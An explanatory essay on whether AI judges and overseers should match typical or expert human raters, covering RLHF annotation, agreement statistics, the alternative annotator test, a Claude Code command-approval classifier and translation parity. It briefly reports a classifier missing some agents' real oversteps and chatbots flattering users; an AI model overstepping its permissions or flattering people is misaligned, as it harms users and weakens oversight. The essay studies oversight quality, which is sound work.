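# Should an AI overseer be held to the typical human standard or the best human standard?

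## AI overseers and the people they are compared with

An AI overseer is an AI system that grades or reviews the work of other AI systems in place of a person. The most common kind is the AI judge, a language model prompted or trained to score or compare outputs. Before a team gives its human raters' work to an AI judge, it has to set a standard for the judge to meet, and the usual one is "as good as a human".

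The team still has to choose which human to compare the model with. Under the typical human standard, the model must do at least as well as the ordinary person who would otherwise hold the job. Under the best human standard, it must match the most capable people available, usually experts with enough time. The team could also compare the model with a consensus panel, a group of people whose separate ratings are combined into one verdict by vote, average or discussion. Or it could score the model against independently verified answers instead of comparing it with people. A model can pass one of these standards and fail another on the same test results.

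Much of the appeal of replacing people is cost. Gu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge*, describe expert assessment as the most comprehensive kind of evaluation, but also as expensive, hard to scale and prone to inconsistency. People still do a lot of this work, though. OpenAI had thousands of contractors helping to improve its models in September 2026, according to Cox (2026), in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, and several of them lost their jobs for having AI do the work. (So a "human" baseline may already have some AI in it.)

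### Rating, grading and reviewing

The job with the longest history is supplying ratings for training. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a developer collects people's preferences between outputs and then trains a model to produce outputs that people would prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, did this for summaries of Reddit posts. Annotators, the people who label or rate items, saw a post with two summaries and picked the better one. The researchers then trained a reward model, which takes a post and a summary and returns a single number, by minimising

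$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_w) - r(x, y_l)\big)$$

averaged over all the comparisons. Here $x$ is the post, $y_w$ the summary the annotator preferred, $y_l$ the one the annotator rejected, $r$ the reward model's number, and $\sigma$ a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The loss falls as the preferred summary's number rises above the other's, so the gap between the two becomes an estimate of the log odds that an annotator would prefer one to the other. In the last step the researchers adjusted the summarising model itself, over many rounds, to earn higher rewards. They added a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, because the reward model had learned nothing about summaries unlike those in its training data.

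The annotators' choices are the only measure of quality in that formula. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, applied the method to general instructions with a team of about 40 contractors. People preferred the outputs of their 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. The researchers noted that the training aligns a model with the stated preferences of a particular group, mostly their own labellers and themselves.

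Reinforcement learning from AI feedback works like reinforcement learning from human feedback, except that a language model, not a person, picks the better of two outputs. This AI overseer usually has written criteria in its prompt. Its choices train the reward model or serve as the reward directly, so the model being trained learns to produce the kind of output the overseer prefers.

Developers need a similar kind of judgement when they compare models on benchmarks, which are shared sets of test questions, because somebody has to mark the answers. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) describes three ways an AI judge can do this, all still in use: comparing two answers and picking one or declaring a tie, scoring a single answer, and marking against a reference solution. GPT-4, the judge studied most closely in the paper, wrongly marked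 answers to some maths problems that it could solve itself. On ten maths questions, with each pair of answers shown in both orders, it accepted a wrong answer in 14 cases out of 20. That fell to 3 out of 20 when the prompt included a solution that GPT-4 had worked out separately.

The newest job for AI overseers is reviewing the actions of AI agents, models that carry out tasks by running commands, editing files and using other software. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default to approve such actions one at a time. In August 2026 Anthropic began handing that approval to an automated classifier, which it wanted to be at least as safe as "an average user clicking through prompts", according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). To test this, a research vendor gave 1,053 paid testers a coding task and, partway through each session, replaced one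 permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused 13.6 per cent of the time, while the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the same commands.

Anthropic was testing its own product, and the testers worked in a practice environment where a careless click had no consequences for them. But if the figure for people is about right, a classifier that caught only one dangerous command in five would also have done better than the average user, and it would have been a poor safeguard. The actual classifier missed 116 of the 1,053 dangerous commands. Anthropic still recommends that users review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, which makes most sense if those users are far more careful than the average tester.

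### Crowd workers, trained raters, experts and panels

Crowd workers take on small paid tasks through online platforms, and research teams often screen them strictly. For *HREF* (2024), a benchmark for how well models follow instructions, the researchers recruited through the platform Prolific and accepted only native English speakers with a bachelor's degree and an approval rating above 99 per cent. They gave 50 of them a qualifying test, kept 16 and paid them $16 an hour. Even this group agreed with one another only 59.5 to 74.3 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of task.

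Trained raters work on one project for longer, under instructions and supervision. Stiennon and colleagues gave their labellers paid training, kept those who were fast enough and agreed with the researchers often enough, answered questions in a shared chat room, and fired the weakest performers as the project went on. Large contractors divide trained raters into grades. GlobalLogic, which supplies raters to Google, has long used "generalist raters" for search and in 2023 added "super raters" for AI products, according to Outlook Business' *Google's AI Moderators Fired for Demanding Better Pay, Trying to Unionise*. The super raters include people with advanced degrees in particular fields, according to Business Standard, so they fall somewhere between trained raters and experts.

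Domain experts are the natural comparison where the work needs specialist knowledge. *Evaluating Large Language Models as Expert Annotators* (2025) used specialist datasets and excluded crowd workers from the comparison because they might not be able to label such material satisfactorily. It scored models against qualified experts' existing labels. Because those labels were the answer key, no model could outscore the experts, and a model that corrected an expert's mistake would be marked wrong. The term "expert" can also be broad. Zheng and colleagues counted their 58 "expert-level" judges, mostly graduate students, as experts because they were more skilled than average crowd workers.

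A panel can combine any of these people, and the rule for combining their judgments matters as much as who they are. For *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025), three undergraduates checked models' answers against known correct ones, and a majority vote settled the few disagreements. Together they produced 10,800 labels in about six hours each, or roughly one label every six seconds per student. *Tiny Moves* (2026) describes a stricter rule, under which an error counts only if two expert raters flag it independently. If each rater spots 80 per cent of real errors, and their misses are unrelated, the pair will confirm only 64 per cent. An AI judge that correctly flags one of the remaining errors is marked wrong.

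### Measuring agreement and error

Most comparisons between models and people rest on agreement, the share of items on which two raters give the same label. For $N$ items with labels $a_i$ from one rater and $b_i$ from the other,

$$A = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}[a_i = b_i]$$

where the bracketed term is 1 when the labels match and 0 when they differ. Raw agreement flatters raters when one label is much commoner than the rest. Anthropic found that Claude Code users approve 97 per cent of permission prompts. Two reviewers who each approved 97 per cent of prompts at random, reading none of them, would still agree on about 94 per cent.

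Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It takes the observed agreement $p_o$, subtracts the agreement $p_e$ that chance alone would give, and divides by the most that anyone could gain over chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

If the two reviewers agreed on 95 per cent of prompts, kappa would be only about 0.14, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Krippendorff's alpha is a related measure that also handles more than two raters, which is one reason *Tiny Moves* uses it. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) gives an idea of how much the comparison group matters. Across text-labelling tasks from 14 papers, language models reached an average alpha of 0.329 with human coders, and crowd workers reached 0.199. The models matched the coders better than the crowd workers did, but 0.329 is still low, and a team that wanted a model to perform at the coders'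 own level would also need to know how well the coders agreed with one another.

Agreement does not show who is right. To measure accuracy, a test needs gold labels, which are the labels used as correct answers when scoring everyone else. They may come from an expert, a vote or a mathematical proof, and any mistakes in them cause mistakes in the scores.

Collecting more ratings reduces random error but not systematic error. A random error varies from rater to rater or from day to day, as when a tired annotator clicks the wrong button. A systematic error is one that raters share and repeat on the same kind of item. Suppose each rater's score equals the true value plus a shared bias $b$ and personal noise with standard deviation $s$. The average of $n$ raters then has noise of only $s/\sqrt{n}$, but its bias is still $b$. If the noise is one point and the bias is half a point, averaging 25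 raters reduces the noise to 0.2 points but leaves the bias at half a point.

AI judges make systematic errors too. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers containing a numbered list and padded each with a reworded copy of the same list, adding no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude-v1 each preferred the padded version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 did so in two. Repeating the comparisons with GPT-3.5 would not have helped much, because its error was systematic.

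### Five raters and one model

A small example shows how far apart the standards can be. Five raters judge the same yes-or-no items, which have verified answers, and are right 60, 70, 75, 80 and 92 per cent of the time.

Their average is 75.4 per cent, so that is the mark for the typical human standard. The mark for the best human standard is 92. For a consensus panel that decides by majority vote, the mark is the chance that at least three of the five are right on a given item. If their errors are independent, adding up the probabilities of all the ways this can happen gives about 90.9 per cent. The vote comes within about a point of the best rater, even though three of its five members are right no more than three times in four. (It gains less when panel members share errors.)

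A model that is right 85 per cent of the time would beat the average rater by almost ten points and beat four of the five individually, but it would fall well short of both the panel and the best rater. A team could truthfully say that the model is better than its human raters, even though keeping all five and letting them vote would give more accurate results. Measured against the verified answers, the model is wrong 15 times in 100. Whether that is tolerable depends on the consequences of the errors, which the raters' scores don't measure.

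The scores change again if nobody has verified the answers and the team uses the best rater's labels as gold labels. A perfect model would score 92, because it would lose a mark for each of the best rater's mistakes. The 85 per cent model would score about 79, assuming its errors are independent of that rater's.

### How agreement between people became the benchmark

The early RLHF papers reported how often their labellers agreed, mainly to check the quality of the data. In the 2020 summarisation work by Stiennon and colleagues, labellers agreed with the researchers 77 per cent of the time on one subset of comparisons, while the researchers agreed with each other 73 per cent. Labellers agreed with one another on 72 per cent of the training comparisons. Where three labellers had judged the same pair, taking their most common answer raised agreement with the researchers from 72 to 77 per cent.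 The researchers agreed with each other on about 65 per cent of the hardest comparisons and 80 per cent of the easiest, and on about 95 per cent when they discussed the cases. "Human-level" agreement on this one task could therefore mean anything from about 65 to 95 per cent, depending on which comparisons people judged and whether they could confer.

Ouyang and colleagues reported similar numbers two years later, with 72.6 per cent agreement among the labellers who supplied the training data and 77.3 per cent among a separate group who had not. The separate group had not taken the screening test, so the less selected people agreed with each other more. The reward models predicted the choices of labellers whose data they had not been trained on 69.6 per cent of the time, only three points below the training labellers' rate of agreement with each other.

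Zheng and colleagues compared GPT-4 with human judges on MT-Bench, a set of 80 open-ended two-part questions, and used the agreement rates to justify using an AI judge. GPT-4 agreed with the human judges on 85 per cent of first-part answers, and the humans agreed with each other on 81 per cent. Those figures leave out ties, which removes about a third of the votes and presumably many of the closest calls. With ties included, the figures were 66 and 63 per cent for the first part and 66 and 67 per cent for the second. Agreement also depended heavily on which models were being compared, rising from about 70 per cent when two models were close in quality to nearly 100 when one was clearly better. When people who had disagreed with GPT-4 saw its reasoning, they called it reasonable in 75 per cent of cases and were willing to change their own answer in 34 per cent. GPT-4 may have noticed something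 they had missed, or it may just have argued persuasively, and open-ended questions have no answer key to check which.

GPT-4 is long out of date, but people still argue that a model is good enough if it agrees with human raters about as often as they agree with each other. This is in effect the typical human standard. For example, if the five raters' errors are independent, two of them picked at random agree on 62.3 per cent of items. A model would match that rate once it was right 74.3 per cent of the time, slightly less often than the average rater. Meeting this standard is therefore weak evidence of how the model would compare with the 92 per cent rater or the panel. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025) observed in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* that the field still had no standard procedure for deciding when a model may replace human annotators, and proposed a statistical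 test.

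## The case for matching the typical human

The argument for the typical human standard is that, without an AI overseer, an ordinary rater or user would go on doing the job, so the model has to beat that person. Calderon and colleagues take this view of research data. They argue that a team should show that a model is a better alternative to recruiting annotators, taking into account the money and effort it saves.

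A higher standard can also leave the worse reviewer in charge. Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code blocked 89 per cent of dangerous commands, far more than the paid testers did. If the company had held it back until it matched an expert who catches 95 per cent, people like those testers would have kept reviewing commands.

### Checking everything or checking well

Cheap overseers can also check far more outputs. Suppose a model produces 10,000 outputs, 200 of them faulty. An expert who spots 95 per cent of the faults she sees, but has time to read only 100 outputs, will see two faulty ones on average and catch 1.9. An overseer that spots only 60 per cent of faults but reads everything will catch 120. The expert would have to read about 6,300 outputs to catch as many.

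False alarms make the comparison less lopsided. If the overseer also flags 5 per cent of the 9,800 sound outputs, it raises 490 false alarms along with its 120 real finds, and someone has to separate the two. If the expert does this with her 100 checks, about 20 of the outputs she checks will be faulty and she will catch roughly 19, ten times as many as she would find by sampling at random.

It matters which faults the overseer misses. If its 80 misses are all of one kind, that kind gets through every time, and an expert who looks only at flagged outputs will never see it. A random sample gives every fault about the same one-in-a-hundred chance of being found, so it would make sense for her to keep some of her checks for random sampling.

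Coverage is a strong reason to use a cheap overseer, but it only weakly supports holding that overseer to the typical human standard. In the example, an overseer that caught 1 per cent of faults would catch two, slightly more than the expert, while performing far below a typical human. The argument also no longer holds where people already check every item, as Claude Code's users did when they approved commands one at a time.

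### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the replacement argument into a statistical procedure. A team gives the same sample of items, usually 50 to 100, to the model and to at least three people. It then leaves one person out and compares how well that person and the model each match the others. For labels, the score on each item is the share of the remaining people who chose the same label. For numerical ratings, the score is the typical distance from the remaining people's ratings, so lower is better.

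The model earns a point on every item where it scores at least as well as the person left out. That person earns a point on every item where they score at least as well as the model, so a tie gives a point to both. Averaging the points over all the items gives two advantage probabilities, $\rho_f$ for the model and $\rho_h$ for the human. The model has the better of the comparison if

$$\rho_f > \rho_h - \varepsilon$$

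where $\varepsilon$ is an allowance for the model's lower cost. A model might clear this line by luck, so the team runs a t-test on the item-by-item differences and counts a win only if the result is statistically significant.

The team repeats this process with each person left out in turn. Running several tests makes it more likely that the model wins at least one by chance, so the team recommends the Benjamini–Yekutieli procedure, which tightens the thresholds until at most 5 per cent of declared wins should be false on average. The model's winning rate is the share of people it beats, and the model passes if that rate is 0.5 or more.

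The threshold of 0.5 is what makes this a typical human standard. A model can lose to half of the annotators, including all the best ones, and still pass. The authors say that a team could set a stricter threshold where the stakes are high. (They also prove that, for labels, the ideal judge under their measure is one that always gives the annotators' majority vote.)

They tried the test on ten datasets. The tasks ranged from restaurant reviews to photographs of skin lesions, and the annotators from crowd workers to experts. The six models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 1.5 Flash and two small open models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral v3. The open models could not process images, which left 56 pairings of a model with a dataset. When prompted without worked examples ("zero-shot"), the models passed in 25 of the 56.

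No model passed zero-shot on SummEval, a set of rated summaries, or on MT-Bench. With four examples in the prompt, two models passed on SummEval, but no model passed on MT-Bench with any of the prompting methods. The MT-Bench result is a little surprising, because Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people on it about as often as people agreed with each other. However, the sample was small. It had 120 items with only about two annotators each, so leaving one out usually left a single person to match.

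A model could pass without being good at the task. In one dataset, eight crowd workers sorted pairs of words into 16 kinds of relationship, and any two of them agreed only a third of the time. GPT-4o passed despite matching the majority label on just 38 per cent of items. The most suspicious pass was on SummEval, where Mistral's ratings barely correlated with people's overall (0.12), but it passed when the researchers tested factual consistency alone. People had given 89 per cent of those summaries the top score for consistency, and Mistral gave the top score about as often. The researchers suggest a correction for labels this lopsided.

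Results also varied within a single job. All the models tested on skin lesions passed on colour features, such as the number of colours, but struggled with asymmetry and irregular borders. A team that checked only the overall score could easily miss this difference.

All six models date from 2024, and developers have since released much stronger ones, so the pass rates are mostly of historical interest. The choice of allowance still matters just as much for a 2026 model.

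### How much the allowance decides

A judge might have an advantage probability of 0.72, against 0.80 for the person left out. Ignoring sampling error, the judge wins at $\varepsilon = 0.2$, where the threshold is 0.60, and at 0.1, where it is 0.70, but loses at 0.05, where it is 0.75. Ties count towards both probabilities, which add up to 1.52, so the judge and the person tied on 52 per cent of items. The person did better on 28 per cent and the judge on 20 per cent.

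Sampling error makes a narrow win very hard to establish. At $\varepsilon = 0.1$, this judge passes by only 0.02, and it would take roughly 3,200 items to show that the margin was not due to chance. At $\varepsilon = 0.2$, about 90 items would be enough.

Results on the real datasets were about as sensitive to the allowance. Calderon and colleagues varied it for four of their models. Above 0.3, all four passed on nearly every dataset, and below 0.05 they failed on every dataset but one. Most of the verdicts therefore depended on the allowance, which the researcher picks.

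The authors suggest an allowance of 0.2 when the annotators are trusted experts, 0.15 for skilled annotators such as trained workers, and 0.1 for crowd workers. They give two reasons for allowing more when the annotators are better. Experts are expensive and hard to find, so replacing them saves more. Unreliable annotators also make the test easier to pass, so a team using them should allow less.

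A simple case shows what the allowance is worth in accuracy. Suppose three annotators are each right a share $p$ of the time on yes-or-no items, the model is right a share $a$ of the time, and all their errors are independent. When the model disagrees with the person left out, one of them must be right. The right one wins the item if the other two annotators are both right, loses it if they are both wrong, and ties if they split. Adding up the cases gives

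$$\rho_h - \rho_f = (2p - 1)(p - a)$$

and, with unlimited items, the model passes when this gap is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The table gives the accuracy it has to exceed.

| Accuracy of each annotator | $\varepsilon = 0.05$ | $\varepsilon = 0.1$ | $\varepsilon = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 89% | 84% | 73% |
| 85% | 78% | 71% | 56% |
| 75% | 65% | 55% | 35% |

The point about unreliable annotators holds up well. If annotators are right 75 per cent of the time, an allowance of 0.2 would pass a model that did worse than a coin toss. The recommended allowance of 0.1 lets the model be 20 percentage points less accurate than these annotators, and the 0.2 recommended for experts lets it be 22 points less accurate than them, so the two settings allow about the same gap in accuracy.

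They are much less alike in errors. A model that replaced the 95 per cent experts could be wrong 27 per cent of the time instead of 5, more than five times as often. (With only 100 items, sampling error would push the bar up from 73 per cent to somewhere in the low eighties.)

Whether the savings justify a higher error rate depends on the cost of a mistake. If an expert's label costs $5 and the model's is nearly free, an error rate 22 percentage points higher is worth accepting only if a mistake costs less than about $23. Some research labelling probably meets that condition. But people tend to hire experts where mistakes are expensive, and for those jobs the saving on labels is a poor guide to how much extra error to allow. Calderon and colleagues list the cost of mistakes among the things a researcher should weigh, but their rule of thumb depends only on the type of annotator.

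A very small allowance can fail a model that is as reliable as the annotators. In the paper's simulations, a model exactly as error-prone as the annotators passed with an allowance of 0.2 and fewer than 50 items, but with allowances below 0.1 it did not pass at any sample size tried, up to 200 items. With no allowance, the model had to be far more reliable than the annotators to pass. A team that combines a small allowance with a small sample is in effect requiring the model to be better than the typical human.

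The paper also warns that a team could deliberately choose careless annotators as a weak comparison group, which the test can't fully prevent. It recommends using experts wherever possible and always publishing how well the annotators agreed with each other.

### Blending in with the raters

In *Can We Hide Machines in the Crowd?*, He, Leng and colleagues (2025) instead require that replacing one of the raters with a model leave the group's statistics almost unchanged. They measure agreement within a group of people with Krippendorff's alpha, then replace each person in turn with the model and measure it again. If the model behaves like a member of the group, alpha should hardly change on average.

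He and his colleagues use an equivalence test for this, because failing to find a difference with an ordinary significance test is weak evidence that there is none. The equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests. One has to rule out a drop in agreement larger than a set margin, and the other a rise larger than that margin. They set the margin by multiplying the difference in alpha between two separate human groups by a fraction that the researcher chooses.

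They tried this with GPT-4o mini on two tasks. For film ratings, they told the model that it was "an average movie watcher", which states the typical human standard almost literally. Alpha was 0.199 with or without the model, and the model passed. For judging the truth of political statements about COVID-19, alpha rose only from 0.098 to 0.100, but the model failed because the scores varied too much for the test to rule out a larger change.

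A pass on the political statements would not have meant much, because the crowd workers barely agreed beyond chance and the model replaced only one of 43 at a time. Even random labels lowered alpha only to 0.090.

Improvement can also make a model fail the equivalence test. A model that agreed with the group much better than its members agreed with each other would push alpha up past the margin and fail, but it would do very well in the alternative annotator test. Requiring a model to blend in may be right if a researcher wants to collect people's varied opinions about films. It makes less sense for an overseer that checks work for mistakes, because the model would have to reproduce the group's usual mistakes too.

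### Human agreement as the working standard in 2026

Many research teams use a third test, which compares how often the model agrees with people to how often people agree with each other. They accept the model if its rate is close to the human rate or falls within the human range.

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?*, compared a judge based on GPT-5.4-mini with human experts. The judge decided whether formulas proposed by other models met scientific requirements, and five experts labelled a sample of the same decisions. The judge's kappa with the experts' majority label was 0.82, while kappa between pairs of experts ranged from 0.82 to 0.91 and averaged 0.87. The researchers accepted the judge because its kappa was within the human range, although at the very bottom of it.

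The comparison is also slightly uneven, because a majority label is less noisy than one person's label, so it is easier to agree with. The five raters in the introduction are right between 60 and 92 per cent of the time, and their majority vote is right about 91 per cent of the time. If all errors are independent, a model that is right 75 per cent of the time would match individual raters on about 63 per cent of items and the majority vote on about 70 per cent. A like-for-like comparison would set the judge's agreement with individual experts against the experts' agreement with each other.

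An AI judge can come close to the human standard in pooled figures but fall well short on one type of behaviour. *EUDAIMONIA* (Huang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Opus 4.6 to judge whether chatbots encourage unhealthy attachment, for example through flattery or by claiming to have feelings. In the first check, the judge agreed with people 86.7 per cent of the time, and people agreed with each other 88.9 per cent of the time. A second study used 20 items for each type of behaviour. On flattery, people agreed with each other 90 per cent of the time, but the judge agreed with them only 70 per cent of the time. Twenty items is a small sample, but judges from two other companies did even worse on them, at 65 per cent each.

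*A Think Block Is Conditioning, Not a Plan* (Xu, Zeng and Zhao, 2026) used a model to score, from 0 to 2, how well generated images showed the right subject. Four people also scored 168 of the images, and the model's kappa with each of them was slightly higher than their average kappa with one another. The paper concludes that replacing the model with a fifth person would not make the measurement more reliable. By the typical human standard, the model is therefore good enough to do the scoring.

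Xu and colleagues then ran a second study comparing images of the same subjects made in different ways. The judge scored images made from a short, correct description of the subject 0.38 points higher than images made from the generator's own long reasoning. Two human annotators put the difference at 0.03. The judge was biased towards the images made from short descriptions, and the first study was too small to detect this. They dropped the claim that the short description was better and reported only that it did as well. If they had stopped at the agreement figures, they would have published a difference that their own annotators could not see.

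Some validations are looser still. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines*, Patel, Hosanagar and colleagues (2026) argued that an AI judge shouldn't be expected to match any single human grader exactly, because human graders of business-school cases don't agree on one score. They based their validation statistics on ten assignments that the same three people had graded. The judge's scores had a rank correlation of 0.54 with the human scores, which may be good enough for ranking models but would be weak evidence for replacing a grader.

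### What people catch when they approve an agent's actions

In research, the typical human is usually someone paid to concentrate on the task. Users who approve a coding agent's commands are trying to get something else done, and Anthropic's 2026 figures give some idea of how well they check. The 97 per cent approval rate alone is weak evidence that they check carelessly, because most commands are probably harmless and a very careful user would also approve nearly all of them.

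The experiment with planted dangerous commands is better evidence. Testers refused 13.6 per cent of the commands overall, but their refusal rate fell as sessions went on. They stopped roughly 17 per cent early in a session and only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts, according to Hyrax, a software site that reported on the study. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes this kind of decline as approval fatigue. The classifier's refusal rate stayed flat.

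The typical human's performance depends on when one measures it. A classifier that caught 10 per cent of dangerous commands would catch fewer than a fresh user but more than a tired one. A defender of the typical human standard can reply that the tired user is the one who would actually be reviewing, and for long sessions that seems right. Some sessions have no reviewer at all. New Claude Code users let the agent run with full automatic approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, and experienced users do so more often, according to The Decoder, a news site that covers AI. In those sessions the typical human catches nothing, so almost any classifier would be an improvement.

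The automatic reviewer also makes errors. Before the August experiment, Anthropic had reported that the reviewer missed 17 per cent of real oversteps by agents and wrongly blocked 0.4 per cent of ordinary actions, according to the security newsletter Resilient Cyber. If 10 out of 10,000 actions were dangerous, a reviewer with those rates would stop about eight of them and block 40 harmless ones. Users who refused 13.6 per cent would stop one or two of the dangerous actions. The comparison is rough because the two sets of rates come from different tests, but the gap is large enough that it would remain even if the rates were off by a fair amount.

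An attentive user might have caught some of the classifier's misses. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* warns that the classifier may allow a risky action when the user's intent is ambiguous or when it lacks context about the user's systems. Users usually know their own intent and systems. Average catch rates don't show this, and a team that replaced users entirely with the classifier would lose some of that knowledge, even if it caught many more dangerous commands overall.

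The same users also seem able to check more carefully when the task is different. According to Hyrax, they reject 39 per cent of the plans that Claude Code proposes, compared with 3 per cent of individual commands. Some of those rejections must be matters of taste, so the figure does not measure errors caught, but the gap suggests that users read plans and approve commands with little attention. The typical human standard takes the existing job as given, and the design of that job may be a large part of why people do it badly. If Anthropic asked users to make fewer, more important decisions, the typical user might become considerably harder for a model to match.

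## The case for matching the best human experts

An AI judge's mistakes spread further than one person's. Ouyang and colleagues had about 40 contractors rating answers, so if they shared the work evenly, each supplied about 2.5 per cent of the ratings. If one contractor always misjudged a kind of answer that made up a tenth of the data, about 0.25 per cent of all the ratings would be wrong as a result. A single AI judge with the same blind spot would misjudge all of those answers, or 10 per cent of the data, and would do so again for every other model it helped to train. It could be as accurate as each contractor and still do more harm than the team it replaced.

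People who want a higher standard take this as a reason to compare the judge with the best raters available. They also argue that much of what models now write is too specialised for ordinary raters. Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026), in *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, say that non-specialists cannot reliably tell whether health advice is clinically appropriate. A novice may go by an answer's tone or length, while a clinician looks at whether it gets the urgency right and separates established treatments from contested ones. (The paper comes from Forum AI, which builds AI judges based on expert standards, so its authors have an interest in the conclusion.)

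A test against non-experts can't reveal errors that only experts notice. Suppose 1,000 answers include 100 with faults that anyone would spot and 50 with faults that only a specialist would spot. A judge that flags only the 100 obvious cases will agree perfectly with careful non-experts, but specialists would find that it misses a third of the faulty answers. It would still agree with the specialists on 95 per cent of all answers, so the team testing it needs to count missed faults as well as bring in better raters.

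Anthropic already asks its models to behave according to a similar standard. Its constitution for Claude (2026) suggests considering what a highly ethical, conscientious and effective professional would do in Claude's position. This doesn't set an accuracy target for an AI overseer, but it is a much more demanding standard than the average user clicking through prompts.

### How the choice of raters changed the verdict on machine translation

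Machine translation researchers had this argument several years before AI judges became common. In March 2018 a Microsoft team reported in *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) that its system translated Chinese news into English as well as professional translators did. The paper defined parity as no statistically significant difference between people's scores for the system's translations and the professionals'. Bilingual crowd workers saw a Chinese sentence with one English translation and rated how accurately it conveyed the meaning, using a slider from 0 to 100. The best version of the system averaged 69.0 and the professional translations 68.5. An older set of human translations of the same sentences averaged only 62.1, so the choice of which human translator the system had to match already mattered a good deal.

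The team collected three scores for each item, dropped workers who failed to notice deliberately spoiled translations, and ran the same evaluation three times. These checks catch careless raters, but they are much less useful against an error that most raters share, especially since nearly the same people took part each time.

Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018), in *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, gave a sample of the same translations to professional translators with an average of 13.7 years' experience. The translators saw a human and a machine version side by side and chose the one that better expressed the meaning of the Chinese original. On single sentences, they chose the machine version 49.5 per cent of the time and the human version 41.4 per cent. That difference was small enough to be chance, so using expert judges did not by itself overturn the parity result.

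The result changed when the professionals could read whole articles. They then preferred the human version by 52 per cent to 37. In one six-sentence article about a phone app, the machine version used the names "Twitter Move Car", "WeChat mobile" and "WeChat Move" for the same app. Each name might pass in a single sentence, but a reader of the whole article can see the inconsistency. An expert standard therefore has to include the conditions experts need to do the job well, since a team that hires experts but shows them only fragments may gain little from them.

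*A Set of Recommendations for Assessing Human–Machine Parity in Language Translation* (Läubli, Castilho and colleagues, 2020) later compared experts and non-experts more directly. Two professional translators and three language-technology researchers ranked translations of the same 299 sentences. The professionals rated the human version significantly above the Microsoft system's. The researchers, all native Chinese speakers, also preferred the human version, but by little more than a third of the margin, and the difference was not significant. The researchers made slightly more comparisons than the professionals, so a shortage of data doesn't explain the lack of significance.

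Five raters is a very small sample, and even the professionals agreed poorly with each other (kappa 0.25, against 0.13 for the researchers). The article also builds on *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), which reported the same pattern, so the two are not independent evidence. The result also depended on the choice of sentences. Half of the original test set was English text that someone had translated into Chinese, and on that half the raters found no significant difference between the human and machine translations.

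The largest comparison came from Google. Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021), in *Experts, Errors, and Context*, took ten translations of each of two test sets, some by people and the rest by leading systems of 2020. Crowd workers and professional translators scored them on the same scale from 0 to 6. These are some of the results for English to German:

| Translation | Crowd workers | Professionals |
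|---|---|---|
| Best human translation | 5.31 | 5.16 |
| Best machine translation | 5.11 | 3.95 |
| Lowest-scoring machine translation | 4.85 | 3.32 |

The professionals scored the best human translation almost as highly as the crowd did, but they marked the best machine translation down by more than a point, so they were not simply harsher. The crowd put all ten translations within half a point of each other.

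The order changed as well. One of the German translations was a deliberate paraphrase, in which linguists had reworded an existing translation as much as they could. The official ratings from that year's translation contest, by a mix of researchers and translators, put it last of the ten. The professionals put it third, above every machine. For Chinese to English, where the contest had used crowd workers, one human translation came last of the nine they rated, and the professionals ranked it second of ten. (The contest's crowd workers compared translations with a reference instead of the Chinese original, so the raters were not the only difference.)

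Freitag and colleagues also had professionals mark every error in each passage, counting 5 points for most major errors and 1 for most minor ones. The machine translations received 2.9 times as many penalty points as the human ones in German and 1.5 times as many in English.

The researchers then used these expert scores to check automatic metrics, which are programs that score translations. Most of the metrics matched the experts' ranking of the translation systems better than the contest's human ratings did, so by the typical human standard they were good enough to replace those raters. But when the researchers added human translations to the ranking, the metrics' average rank correlation with the experts for German fell from 0.64 to 0.12 (1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship). The metrics ranked the machine systems fairly well but were poor at recognising that the human translations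 were better. A team that had compared the metrics only with the contest's raters would have had no reason to look for this weakness.

Translation metrics have improved a great deal since then. Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025), in *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, tested human annotators the same way as the metrics and found that the best metrics often ranked level with or above them. They also gave reasons to be cautious about calling this parity. Although the 2018 and 2020 results don't show how well machines translate or score translations now, they are still good evidence that two groups of people can judge the same text differently, and that a claim of human parity can depend on which group a team asks.

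### Where AI judges agree with the public more than with professionals

A similar gap has appeared with AI judges. In *Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024), ten registered dietitians and ten clinical psychologists each compared 25 pairs of answers to questions in their own field. GPT-4 judged the same pairs, and ten lay people per field later did too.

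| Agreement on the better answer | Dietetics | Mental health |
|---|---|---|
| Experts with each other | 75% | 72% |
| GPT-4 with experts | 64% | 60% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with experts | 68% | 64% |
| GPT-4 with lay people | 80% | 80% |
| GPT-4, told to act as an expert, with lay people | 76% | 76% |

GPT-4 agreed with lay people more often than the experts agreed with each other, so it would have looked excellent if the researchers had tested it only against lay people. It agreed with the experts 11 or 12 points less often than they agreed with each other. Telling it to act as an expert moved it towards the experts and away from the public, but only by four points.

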